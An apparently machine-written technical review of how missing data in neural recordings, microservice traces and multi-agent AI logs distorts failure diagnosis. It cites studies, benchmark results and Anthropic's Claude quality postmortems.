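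Recording more neurons at the end of the chain moves the error but doesn't remove it. Qian and colleagues proved that as the chain grows longer and the number of recorded neurons stays fixed, the inferred wiring among them approaches the true wiring, except that the earliest recorded neuron gains a self-connection of strength 1. This self-connection, which keeps the neuron's activity from fading, takes the place of all the upstream input that wasn't recorded.

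This error doesn't occur in symmetric circuits, in which any two neurons influence each other equally. The activity of such a circuit splits into patterns that fade independently, each at its own rate. For a single recorded neuron, the formula gives a weighted average of the strengths with which these patterns sustain themselves, which can't exceed the largest of those strengths. With more neurons recorded, the slowest inferred pattern still fades at least as fast as the slowest true one, and the same holds for the second slowest, and so on. A line attractor in a symmetric circuit also shows up correctly in a small sample, because the average gives slow patterns extra weight. The argument doesn't apply to a chain, where each link passes its activity to the next and there are no such independent patterns.

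A symmetric circuit avoids the false memory, but the formula still includes the term for hidden influence. Two recorded neurons that both connect to a hidden one can therefore still look directly connected.

Qian and colleagues tried several other fitting methods on nonlinear networks, and all of them produced the wrong kind of dynamics, many with rhythms that the true circuit lacked. Adding spare units to the fitted network to represent the missing neurons didn't fix the problem either. These results don't show that the line attractors reported in real brains are false. A real line attractor would also produce a high score, so Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the activity directly to tell real attractors from spurious ones.

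### Errors that repeat from one fit to the next

In *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026) simulated neurons that respond to other recorded neurons, to an outside stimulus, and to unrecorded activity. Different combinations of these influences can fit the recordings equally well, but the estimates were consistently wrong in the same direction rather than scattered among the combinations. Repeated analyses may therefore not show the disagreement that would warn researchers that several explanations fit the data.

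A model of one neuron shows how the direction arises. Let its activity be $y_t=a\,y_{t-1}+b\,x_t+\epsilon_t$, where $x$ is the stimulus and $\epsilon$ combines private noise with a hidden input. Suppose that a fraction $g$ of the hidden input carries over from each step to the next, while the stimulus is fresh every time. Their formula for the error in $a$ then reduces to

$$\hat a-a=\frac{g}{1-ga}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{hidden}}}{V_y}$$

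where $V_{\text{hidden}}$ is the variance of the hidden input and $V_y$ the variance of the neuron's activity. If the neuron's past has no effect on it ($a=0$), but 90% of the hidden input carries over and it makes up half of the variance, the estimate comes out at 0.45. If nothing carries over, the error vanishes, because the hidden input is then indistinguishable from ordinary noise. When the stimulus also persists over time, part of its influence gets credited to the neuron's own past, so the estimate of $b$ comes out too small.

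Sachdeva and colleagues found signs of this in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and the auditory cortex and hippocampus of rats. Common methods typically overestimated how much the recorded neurons influenced each other and underestimated the influence of the outside world, although the size of these errors varied between datasets. This evidence is less direct than the simulations because nobody knows the true values in those animals, so the team compared the common methods with its own improved method.

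That method determines which connections exist before estimating how strong they are. It relies on most possible connections being absent. Adding a term for unrecorded activity did not by itself remove the errors. The allowance for "something we don't log" in the planner example has a similar limit, since it can't identify the actual cause.

### What a wiring diagram adds

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested how much prior knowledge of the connections helps in predicting the activity of 36 units in the visual and motor pathway of a simulated young zebrafish. The simulated fish turns and swims in response to moving patterns.

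Before any models were fitted, the true model of the circuit was run without its visual input. It predicted activity less accurately than a crude rule that activity stays at its recent average. Without input the model settles to rest, whereas moving patterns kept the simulated circuit active. Anyone ranking models by accuracy without that input would have rejected the correct one.

They then restored the input and had a language model search for programs that predicted the activity. The best program beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten, but its accuracy collapsed on a moving pattern that was not in its training data. In the true circuit, one group of neurons responds to signals from an earlier group. The program largely left out those signals and replaced them with a loop from the later group back to itself, just as a loop had replaced upstream input in the chain.

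A second search also used the wiring diagram, which showed which connections exist but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The error in the inferred connections fell more than thirtyfold, and the winning program recovered most of the missing details, including which connections were inhibitory. It also performed much better on the new pattern.

Lueckmann and colleagues recorded all 36 units and left partial recording to future work, so their result shows only that structural knowledge can rule out a false mechanism when the data are otherwise complete. A well-known study of a microprocessor had already shown that complete data alone may not be enough. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, also point out that a wiring diagram does not specify the properties of the individual neurons.

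A model may reconstruct hidden variables well and still get the mechanism wrong. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron and withheld the state of its "gates", the variables that control the flow of ions. In one type of experiment, they could afterwards recover one of the gates with over 99% of its variance explained, only slightly more than the 97.6% explained by the voltage alone. The model's equations for how that gate changed over time still disagreed with the true ones.

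### What applies to agents

The problem of a hidden common cause applies almost unchanged to agents. Suppose the shop from the refund example adds a shipping agent that prints return labels and looks up the customer's reference in the same memory as the support agent. The trace doesn't record that memory. It shows the support agent working on order B and, a minute later, the shipping agent printing a label for order B, so the shipping agent seems to have copied the support agent's mistake. If an engineer rewrote the support agent to ignore the memory, the labels would still be wrong, because the shipping agent reads the memory itself.

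Agent steps are discrete and mostly ordered, while neurons act all at once and feed back on each other. The order helps diagnosis because a later step can't have caused an earlier one, but it doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. In the three-neuron example, $a$ also came before $b$, which was part of why the false connection was convincing.

A diagnosis based on a partial agent trace can likewise attribute the effects of everything upstream to the first component in view. In the shortened refund trace, order B first appears at the refund tool, so the tool looks like the origin. The mathematics differs, because diagnosing a single refund doesn't involve fitting a covariance table. But in both cases the cause has to be chosen from what was recorded, and the earliest visible sign of trouble is the most obvious candidate. Most agent runs pass information forward from step to step, so they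 resemble the chain far more than the symmetric circuit, and the exemption for symmetric circuits is of little help.

The 5% in Qian and colleagues' experiment and the 50% at which Simeon's gains levelled off can't tell a team how much of an agent run to log. Both figures depend on there being many similar cells with overlapping activity, so that a sample can partly stand in for the rest. The components of an agent don't substitute for one another in this way. Logging six of the seven steps in the refund run would not help much if the missing step were the memory lookup.

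Developers also have advantages over neuroscientists. They usually have something like a wiring diagram already, because the program's code determines which component can call which. The diagram may miss informal routes, such as two agents editing the same file, but developers can use it to rule out many false explanations with almost no effort. More importantly, they can choose to log a component. Neuroscientists need thousands of samples and a regression to infer where a spike came from, because spikes carry no label identifying their source. An agent's memory can record that it returned R-1, and the order register can record that it received R-1 and from which component. One run is then enough to establish the route the reference took.

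Teams that can't log everything could use shotgun recording, keeping full detail for the memory and the register in some runs, and for the register and the payments agent in others. This can reveal how a recurring fault usually spreads, provided that the rotation covers the relevant pairs and the system stays the same throughout. Changing the model or instructions partway through would mix records of two different systems. Pooled records also describe typical runs, so they can't recover what the memory returned in the particular run that refunded order B.

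The choice of what to record must also not depend on what happened in the run. The guarantees for missing channels in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) require that the pattern of missing data is known and depends only on observed outside variables. In its study of human brain recordings, the researchers dropped the channels at the sites they were stimulating, which they knew for every trial. A logging system that keeps full detail only when a tool reports an error breaks this condition. The refund tool reported success, so with such a system the shop would have kept almost no record of its failure.

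## Gaps in software traces: unrecorded services, sampling and lost data

Engineers diagnosed failures from partial traces long before language-model agents existed. Many large websites run as microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. An agent system made of models, tools and databases has much the same structure, and its developers often use the same tracing tools. Those tools lose data in well-known ways, and researchers have measured how some of the losses affect diagnosis.

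### How a service drops out of a trace

Each service records only its own work. The first service to receive an outside request creates one identifier for the whole trace and another for its own span. When it calls a second service, its instrumentation puts both identifiers in a header, a field that travels with the request. The second service's instrumentation reads the header, starts a span with the same trace identifier, and records the caller's span as the parent. Both services send their finished spans to a collector, a program that gathers telemetry and passes it to storage.

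A call graph combines many traces. It has a node for each service that emitted spans, and an arrow from one service to another if a span in the second has a parent in the first. A service can go missing from it in several ways:

| What happened | What the investigator sees |
|---|---|
| The service has no instrumentation but passes the header on | Its caller seems to have called the next service directly |
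| The service has no instrumentation and drops the header | The trace stops at the caller, and later services start a new one |
| The service records its own span but drops the header | The trace stops at this service, and later services start a new one |
| Sampling discarded the run | No trace of this run, though other runs look normal |
| The collector crashed before storing the service's spans | Later spans name a parent that isn't in storage |
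| The storage period ran out | No trace, because the investigation began too late |

Only the crashed collector leaves an explicit sign of the gap, and only if the missing service had called another service whose spans survived. The case in the first row is the most misleading because the trace looks complete and shows a direct call that never happened.

If the order register in the refund case were a bought-in product with no instrumentation, and the shop recorded everything else in full, the trace would show R-1 leaving the support agent and order B reaching the payments agent. The investigator could tell that something turned R-1 into order B. But the trace would be the same whether R-1 was outdated or R-1 was the right reference and the register held a bad entry for it.

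Tracing every service takes a lot of work. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha et al., 2026) cites systems with as many as 1,500 services, often in several programming languages, and research in which engineers spent hours adding a few tens of lines of tracing code to a single component. Closed-source components may not allow such changes at all. Some newer tools avoid changing the program by watching its network traffic from within the operating system, but they can't guarantee that the program will copy the trace header from the request it received to the requests it sends.

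### Sampling

Storing every trace of a busy system is expensive, so many teams keep a random sample. In the simplest scheme, the first service decides by chance at the start of a run whether to keep it, and passes that decision along with the identifiers. If the sampling rate is 1% and 20 runs fail, the chance that at least one of the failures leaves a trace is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

In the other 82% of such incidents, the investigator has no failed trace to look at. The chance of having two to compare is below 2%, and an incident would need 299 failures to have a 95% chance of leaving at least one failed trace.

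Dropped headers make the gaps from sampling worse. A service that receives no trace identifiers starts a new trace, which is sampled independently of the first. If each trace has a 1% chance of being kept, both halves of a run survive in about one of every 10,000 runs.

Random sampling keeps the same share of failures from every cause, on average, so if 30% of failures start in the memory, about 30% of the sampled failures will too. But an investigator with one stored failure may assume that the other 19 had the same cause. A team can reduce that risk by waiting for more failures or raising the sampling rate. It can also wait until each run ends to decide whether to store it, and keep every run that crashed or timed out, although this would miss failures like the refund.

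### Loss that grows during failures

Other losses are not random. *ARMOR* (Qian, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how monitoring programs on busy machines run out of memory and crash, and how operations teams cut back on tracing during traffic surges to leave bandwidth for customers. Surges and memory shortages also cause failures, so the data tend to disappear during the incidents that engineers most need to investigate.

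Lost traces can greatly distort a diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 runs of an agent fail, half because the search index was overloaded and half because the model misread its instructions. The trace collector runs on the same machine as the index and loses 90% of traces during an overload, but only 10% at other times. The stored traces then cover 50 failures from the overload and 450 from the model. An engineer who reads every stored trace correctly will conclude that the model causes 90% of failures.

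In general, if cause $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of failures and a fraction $k_i$ of its traces survive, its share of the stored failures is

$$\frac{p_i\,k_i}{\sum_j p_j\,k_j}$$

The shares are right on average when every cause has the same survival rate, however low, because the $k$'s cancel. When the rates differ, the shares are wrong, and collecting more failures doesn't correct them.

An engineer who knew both survival rates could correct the figures by dividing 50 by 0.1 and 450 by 0.9, which gives 500 each. But estimating a survival rate for each cause requires knowing the causes of the runs that left no trace. Checking whether the loss depends on conditions is easier. A counter of runs per minute, kept separately from the collector, should rise and fall with the number of stored traces. If the counter holds steady during an incident while fewer traces are stored, the surviving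 traces may not be typical.

The same bias can occur within one trace. An overloaded service is more likely than its callers to lose spans, while the callers record that they waited and timed out, so the earliest visible sign of trouble is in a caller.

### Finding faults in services without traces

Pham and colleagues tested what happens when some services have no traces. They used three demonstration systems common in this research: two online shops, Online Boutique and Sock Shop, and a booking system, Train Ticket. As supplied, the systems had tracing for 7 of Online Boutique's 11 services, none of Sock Shop's 11, and 27 of Train Ticket's 64.

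They let each system run normally for ten minutes under simulated traffic and then disrupted one service. The faults were overloaded processors, memory leaks, heavy disk use, exhausted network sockets, network delays and lost packets. They introduced each of the six faults three times in each of five services, for 90 cases per system and 270 in all. The task was to rank the services by how likely each was to be the source.

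Many automated methods look for the faulty service by ranking the nodes of the call graph. TraceRCA, for example, ranks a service higher if many abnormal traces and few normal ones pass through it. No recorded trace passes through a service that emits no spans, so the method can't rank it. The service's own metrics and logs may show the fault clearly, but methods that attach such data to nodes of the graph can't use them, because the service has no node. If only 60% of failures start in services on the graph, a method that ranks only those services can identify the source at most 60% of the time.

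Pham and colleagues designed their own method, TORAI, to work without a call graph. It measures how far each service's metrics, logs and traces have moved from their normal values, and groups services whose readings are similarly abnormal. Within each group it then looks for the service whose changes seem to cause the others. These are TORAI's results with and without traces:

| System | Services with traces | Right service ranked first, without traces | Ranked first, with traces | In top three, without traces | In top three, with traces |
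|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | 7 of 11 | 80% | 83% | 95% | 95% |
| Sock Shop | 0 of 11 | 84% | – | 96% | – |
| Train Ticket | 27 of 64 | 74% | 77% | 84% | 92% |

The traces made little difference on the small system, but on Train Ticket they halved the number of cases in which the right service was missing from the top three. At an internet provider with over 50 million users, where logs were unavailable, TORAI ranked the right component first in six of ten real failures and among the top three in all ten.

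Two earlier methods that depend on traces could not diagnose failures in Sock Shop. TraceRCA ranked the right service first in 10% of cases on Online Boutique and 66% on Train Ticket, although tracing covered a larger share of Online Boutique. The systems differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the percentage of services covered is not a reliable measure of how well a team can diagnose failures.

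Some methods did well with metrics alone. CIRCA ranked the right service first in 74% of Sock Shop cases and in the top three in 92%. It takes a call graph as an input, and Sock Shop had no traces to build one from. When Pham and colleagues added logs, CIRCA's first choice was right only 1% of the time. They blame designs that try to build a causal graph from every available measurement at once.

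Traces mattered much more for a method called RCD. Using only metrics, its first choice was right in 59% of cases on Online Boutique but only 9% on Train Ticket. Using only traces, it was right in 53% of cases on Train Ticket. Whether a missing channel makes diagnosis fail therefore depends on the system and the method as well as the channel.

The published scores for BARO, another metrics-based method, are best disregarded. Its coarse-grained results for Online Boutique and Train Ticket are identical to two decimal places for every fault, which is hard to believe for systems of 11 and 64 services. The same rows appear in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the TORAI study. TORAI's rows differ between the two systems.

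The choice of faults also explains much of TORAI's success without traces. An overloaded processor shows up in the affected service's processor readings, which Pham and colleagues collected for all three systems, so services missing from the traces were still visible in the metrics. An outdated memory entry doesn't slow anything down or use more memory, so a method like TORAI would have nothing to measure. Pham and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If a programming error shows up only in later services, TORAI ranks those services at the top, and engineers have to trace the problem back from there.

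TORAI did locate one programming error, an incorrect parameter value in Online Boutique's shopping-cart service. That service produced an error message naming the file and line, whereas the refund run contained no error message until the final check.

### When a missing value counts as zero

TORAI gives every service three severity scores, one each for metrics, logs and traces. For each measurement $x_t$ it takes the largest departure from normal during the failure, in units of the usual variation:

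$$\rho=\max_t \frac{|x_t-\mu|}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average before the failure and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. TORAI then combines each source's measurements into one score. If a service has no data from a source, its score for that source is zero, the same score it would get if the data showed nothing unusual.

This does little harm when the source is missing for every service. In Sock Shop all the trace scores are zero, so they don't affect the order. The trouble comes when some services have traces and others don't. Take a faulty service without traces and a healthy caller that has been slowed down by it, with invented scores:

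| Service | Metrics | Logs | Traces | Average, counting the gap as zero | Average of recorded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty service | 8 | 6 | Missing | 4.7 | 7 |
| Its caller | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The faulty service is worse than its caller on both sources they share, but the zero makes it look healthier. TORAI's later search for causes may not correct this, because it ranks the groups by severity first and then looks for causes only within each group. If the caller is in a more severe group, it ranks above the faulty service. TORAI lets a service belong to more than one group, so the error won't always occur.

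In an experiment that fits this account, Pham and colleagues removed the traces of randomly chosen services in steps of 10% and averaged TORAI's accuracy over lists of one to five suspects. On Train Ticket, the average fell from 89% with the original traces to 71.6% with 70% removed, when about eight of the 64 services still had traces. It recovered to 83% with no traces at all. They attribute the worse result with partial traces to noise from incomplete trace data. The zeros would produce the same pattern, but Pham and colleagues did not test that explanation separately.

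A team could leave missing sources out of the average, as in the last column of the table. An average of two scores is less reliable than an average of three, but scoring a missing source as zero means treating missing data as evidence of health, which nothing in the record supports.

### When a whole channel goes dark

Qian, Gao and colleagues studied a broader loss, in which all of a system's metrics, logs or traces stop arriving at once. Many programs that combine the three need a value in every position, so they fill the gap with a constant, usually zero. If the program that reports processor and memory use has crashed, the zeros make the service look healthy but idle. If the software has already rescaled the readings to average zero, the filled gap looks like ordinary behaviour.

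Their own method, ARMOR, marks a missing channel as missing and gives it less weight. Let $r_k$ be the relevance that the model assigns to channel $k$, and let $o_k$ be 1 if its data arrived and 0 if they did not. The channel's weight is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_k=r_k+(1-o_k)\,b_k$$

where $b_k$ is a negative number that the model learns in training. If all three channels are equally relevant and $b_k=-2$ for the one that is missing, its weight drops from 33% to 6%, and the other two share the rest. In training, the model practises on records from which the program has deleted whole channels at random.

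Qian, Gao and colleagues evaluated ARMOR using 210 failures from a simulated online shop and 133 from a bank's management system, keeping the later failures for the test. They compared it with ART, a strong earlier method built for complete data. To make the comparison fair, they trained ART on data with the same deletions and filled the gaps with whichever of three methods worked best in each case.

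Losing logs or traces had a limited effect, but ART became much worse at naming the faulty component when it lost metrics. ARMOR was more than 60% more accurate than ART when metrics were missing. With complete data, its lead had been 17% on the shop and 3% on the bank, averaged over lists of one to five suspects. Qian, Gao and colleagues argue that logs and traces have too little signal to make up for lost metrics, because they record separate events while metrics supply a reading at every time step. Losing metrics would probably matter less when diagnosing an agent that chose the wrong order, since processor readings don't contain order numbers.

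Replacing ARMOR's marker for missing data with zeros lowered its average accuracy at naming the component from 91.0% to 87.5% on the shop and from 89.3% to 85.6% on the bank. The higher figures match ARMOR's scores on complete data, so this comparison seems to measure the harm of training with zeros rather than the harm of zeros during an actual outage.

The experiments also don't reproduce the most worrying feature of real outages, which is that the fault itself can determine which data survives, as it did in the overloaded search index. Qian, Gao and colleagues took complete records of each failure and deleted channels afterwards, so the loss was unrelated to the fault. ARMOR also requires information about which channels are missing. A missing metric is easy to identify if it should arrive every minute, but a service with an empty log may have lost its messages or had nothing to report.

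### Two investigations at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Three separate bugs in the systems that run the model had caused the decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem, its engineers' report on the incident.

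A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour on 31 August. A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A bug in the compiler that translates programs for the chip affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

A developer whose agent failed because of one of these bugs would have had little chance of finding the cause, because the model-call span listed the same provider and model name whether the request reached a healthy server or a faulty one. The developer would probably have suspected their own prompt or the model.

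Anthropic's engineers could see the servers but also had trouble diagnosing the bugs, which produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. An engineer looking for a single cause of all the complaints might well have rejected the faulty TPU setting, because some complaints predated it and others came from users of unaffected models. Those complaints showed that the setting was not the only cause, but it could still have caused others.

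Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, as quoted in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the postmortem (Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the final answer can miss an error that the model later corrects, even if the same error would ruin a different task.

Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users, but it kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs and probably skewed the examples they did have. One bug put odd characters or broken code into answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Users notice such faults more easily than a slightly worse answer. If they also report them more often,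 the reports overstate how common those faults are, just as the surviving traces overstated the share of failures caused by the model.

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that by 9 September the company had fixed two bugs, affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. It was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, which neither bug explained. The postmortem eight days later described three bugs, including the faulty TPU setting that had affected Opus 4.1. If the engineers had treated the first two bugs as a complete diagnosis, they would have had to dismiss the Opus 4.1 complaints as noise.

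Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the agent's quality to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. The third change, shipped on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

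Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. At first, neither the staff's own use of Claude Code nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers used a wider set of tests and removed the lines of the instructions one at a time.

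Users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits unusually quickly, which seemed unrelated to the agent's forgetfulness. Anthropic believes that the reasoning bug's deletions stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, so each request used up more of the user's allowance. If so, both problems had the same cause, which users could not see.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the other repositories needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not.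 Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

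## Missing prompts, inputs and decisions in agent traces

Uninstrumented services and sampling leave whole steps or runs out of the record. A trace can also list every step in the right order but omit the text each model call received and the choice the agent made at each step. Counting spans would not reveal these omissions.

### Outputs without inputs

Many agent logs contain only what each agent wrote. This seems to lose little, because one agent's output should become the next agent's input. In practice, the program that runs the agents assembles each input, and Chen and colleagues treat this assembly as a separate function. If $h_{t-1}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, the program builds the input $x_t$ from it, and the agent whose turn it is, $a(t)$, produces the output $y_t$:

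$$x_t=\phi(h_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=\pi_{a(t)}(x_t)$$

The function $\phi$ can add instructions for the agent's role, drop old messages, shorten a document or insert a tool's result. An output-only log contains $y_1$ to $y_T$ but neither the inputs nor $\phi$. When $y_t$ is wrong, the investigator often can't tell whether the agent mishandled a good input or correctly handled a bad one.

Suppose the shop from the refund example kept only outputs. The log would show R-1 coming from the memory, order B coming from the register, and the payments agent requesting a refund on B. In the full run, the payments agent also had the customer's request and instructions to compare it with the order, so it missed the error. But it could have produced the same output if the program had passed it only the order number, or if the request had dropped off the start of a long conversation. In either of those cases,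 telling the agent to compare more carefully would not help, because it had no request to compare with the order.

Some output-only logs include snippets of an agent's reasoning or descriptions of its tool calls. Chen and colleagues point out that these still don't show which instructions and messages the agent had when it decided.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failure logs that record only outputs. Chen and colleagues analysed all of them and concluded that in at least 21%, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs. In one case, they re-ran the original system to restore the missing inputs, which largely removed the ambiguity. The 21% figure is their own judgement, but it fits the original labelling, in which each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

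Ambiguous cases also limit what a score on that benchmark can mean, because the experts labelled the failures from the same kind of log that the methods receive. Where the outputs fit two origins equally well, the label is partly a guess, and a method that names the other origin counts as wrong. If 21% of the cases were like this and a method were right about all the others, it could expect to score

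$$0.79+0.21\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.895$$

The best recent methods identify the right step in fewer than half of cases, so ambiguous labels can explain only a small part of their errors.

### Removing inputs from complete traces

To measure how much the missing inputs matter, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of failures with complete traces. They ran three agent systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, and Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a fixed set of specialists. Both worked on general questions that require web research and tools. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that was given software bugs to fix. Of 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 by Captain-Agent, 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-Agent.

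A small program between the agents and the language model copied every request, every reply and the resulting tool calls, without changing the agents' own code. The traces therefore contain the inputs $x_t$ as the model received them, so nobody has to reconstruct them from earlier outputs.

Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems labelled the failures. For each failure, they named the responsible component and the step at which failure became inevitable, and marked whether they were confident. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and checked samples of one another's labels. Their agreement before the discussions (0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step) is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues say they divided the traces evenly among the three annotators but don't state how many traces more than one person labelled.

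In the main experiment, GPT-4o diagnosed each failure. It could list the outputs of all steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer when ready. Chen and colleagues then removed the step inputs, the metadata, or both. The metadata covers the whole run and includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

| What GPT-4o could see | Right agent | Right step |
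|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither (outputs only) | 54% | 17% |

Removing the metadata lowered step accuracy by 7 points and removing the inputs lowered it by 11, but removing both lowered it by only 13. The task and the agents' instructions appear in both the metadata and the inputs, so a model that loses one copy can still read the other.

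Complete traces raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%, a relative gain that Chen and colleagues summarise as a 76% improvement. A team that stops recording inputs and metadata would lose 43% of its correct step diagnoses and 18% of its correct agent diagnoses. Agent accuracy probably falls less because a run has fewer agents than steps, and an agent's name and outputs already indicate much about its role.

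In a simpler version of the test, GPT-4o read the whole trace at once. When the trace included only outputs, the model named the right step in 16% of cases, close to its reported 12.5% to 13.5% on Who&When. The two benchmarks contain different failures, but the similar scores suggest that missing inputs partly explain the low initial scores on Who&When.

### Why complete traces still leave most steps wrong

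GPT-4o named the right step only about 30% of the time, even when it was given the complete trace and either the correct answer to each task or the results of the software tests. Production teams often lack those answers and test results, and without them GPT-4o's step accuracy was 26%.

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer methods have not done much better. *ReCast*, from October 2026, reports a best step accuracy of 35.7% on the Captain-Agent failures and 27.0% on the Magentic-One failures. Zhu and Pu tested five 2026 models on 218 of the TraceElephant failures, and the models identified the right step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases. The models would probably do better with complete traces, because Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters by cutting out its middle.

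GPT-4o was much better at finding the step responsible for a failure when that step came late in the run. Chen and colleagues divided Magentic-One's failures into three groups by how early the responsible step came, and GPT-4o found it in 8% of the early cases, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. Most of Magentic-One's failures begin early, often when the orchestrator breaks the task down badly, and a bad breakdown may look sensible until something later fails. A late fault is more likely to appear near a visible contradiction.

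*ReCast* reports related evidence from inside a language model. As a model reads a trace, it computes a long list of numbers for each step, and other methods use these numbers to search for the origin of a failure. In the traces *ReCast* examines, the numbers for the origin step are very similar to those for the steps around it, so an early mistake can be fully recorded and still not stand out.

The scoring may also account for part of the 70%. A prediction must match the labelled step exactly, and the label depends on which component was supposed to catch the error. In the refund run, a method that identified the memory lookup would count as wrong if the annotators had chosen the payments agent, although either answer would be useful to an engineer.

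### Faults that take effect later

Researchers have to infer the origin of a natural failure, so they can't be sure which missing field hid it. Zhu and Pu avoided this problem in TelemetrySuffBench by inserting the faults themselves.

Zhu and Pu's program generates runs in which a set of components must update one support ticket, document or order. Nine kinds of component can take part, including a planner, a memory, a retrieval step and a guard rail that checks for unsafe actions. Each task has a correct record and a wrong one, both with valid references in a register. To create a fault, the program makes one component output the reference to the wrong record. Nothing visibly changes at first. Several ordinary steps follow before another component looks up the reference and gets the wrong record, which they call activation. A tool then updates that record successfully, and the final check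 fails.

The refund run follows the same pattern. The origin is the memory lookup at step 2, the activation is at step 4, where the register converts R-1 into order B, and the symptom is the refund at step 6. The check fails at step 7.

There are six kinds of wrong reference, including an outdated version, a misleading alias, and a token left over from an earlier attempt. The main collection contains 96 healthy runs and 216 faulty runs, with 24 of the faulty runs starting at each of the nine kinds of component.

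In the first experiment, Zhu and Pu showed every run to five models in six views. The models were Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| View | What it contains | Detection (F1) | Right origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the hidden labels | 99.3–100 | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Step types, statuses, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100 | At most 0.5% |
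| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Generic identity, tool, observation, status and link fields | 99.5–100 | At most 0.5% |
| OpenInference-compatible | The same generic fields | 99.5–100 | At most 0.5% |
| Content-redacted | Step types, statuses and links, with a placeholder for all text | 78.9–100 | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Step order, types, statuses and links only | 82.7–100 | 0% |

The high detection scores are not very impressive, because the final check is marked "failed" in every view and a model only has to read that status. The scores are still a warning to teams that judge their logging by whether it catches failures, because a team with any of the three middle views would catch almost all of these failures but almost never learn where they began.

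With the three views that kept detection near 100, the models blamed the tool's update in 98% to 99% of cases. With the structural view, which contains the least information, they declined to name an origin 47.7% of the time and blamed the final check 38.9% of the time, and most of the remaining answers were invalid. So some extra detail about what the tool did turned many refusals into definite answers, but almost none of those answers were correct.

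### Seven kinds of missing field

The second experiment was more precise. Zhu and Pu sorted every field in the trace into seven groups and removed one group at a time from 216 of the runs, 144 of them faulty. This is what each group would contain in the refund run:

| Group | Example from the refund run |
|---|---|
| Identity | The component at step 2 is the memory |
| Decision content | The reference selected is R-1 |
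| Provenance | The register lists R-1 for order B and R-2 for order A |
| Links between steps | Step 3 received its reference from step 2 |
| Tool inputs and state changes | The refund tool received order B |
| Check results | Required order A, found order B |
| Status | Step 7 failed |

The models identified the right step in 40.3% to 100% of the faulty runs when all seven groups were present. Without decision content, every model scored zero for every task type, every kind of wrong reference and every origin component.

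Some of that loss was unavoidable. Without decision content, the two runs in each matched pair look identical, so each view has two possible origins and accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

The models scored zero across 720 attempts, and missing information alone doesn't explain that. They didn't know which two components were possible, but random guesses would sometimes have been right. They could also have answered that the evidence was insufficient, but they chose the activation step 98.1% of the time, the equivalent of blaming the register at step 4 of the refund run. A better reader of the same records could score at most 50%, and going higher would require the missing field.

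The models named the right component in 11.1% of cases, but this was a side effect of the design. In one run in nine, the component that handled the activation had also introduced the fault, so always choosing the activation step would produce the same score.

Removing provenance did less damage, but the effect varied widely by model, with accuracy falling to between 9.0% and 66.0%. Two-thirds of all answers moved to the activation step. The refund run shows why. An investigator who reads that the memory returned R-1 but can't see the register's list can't tell that R-1 is the wrong reference. With only the list, the investigator knows what R-1 means but not which component introduced it.

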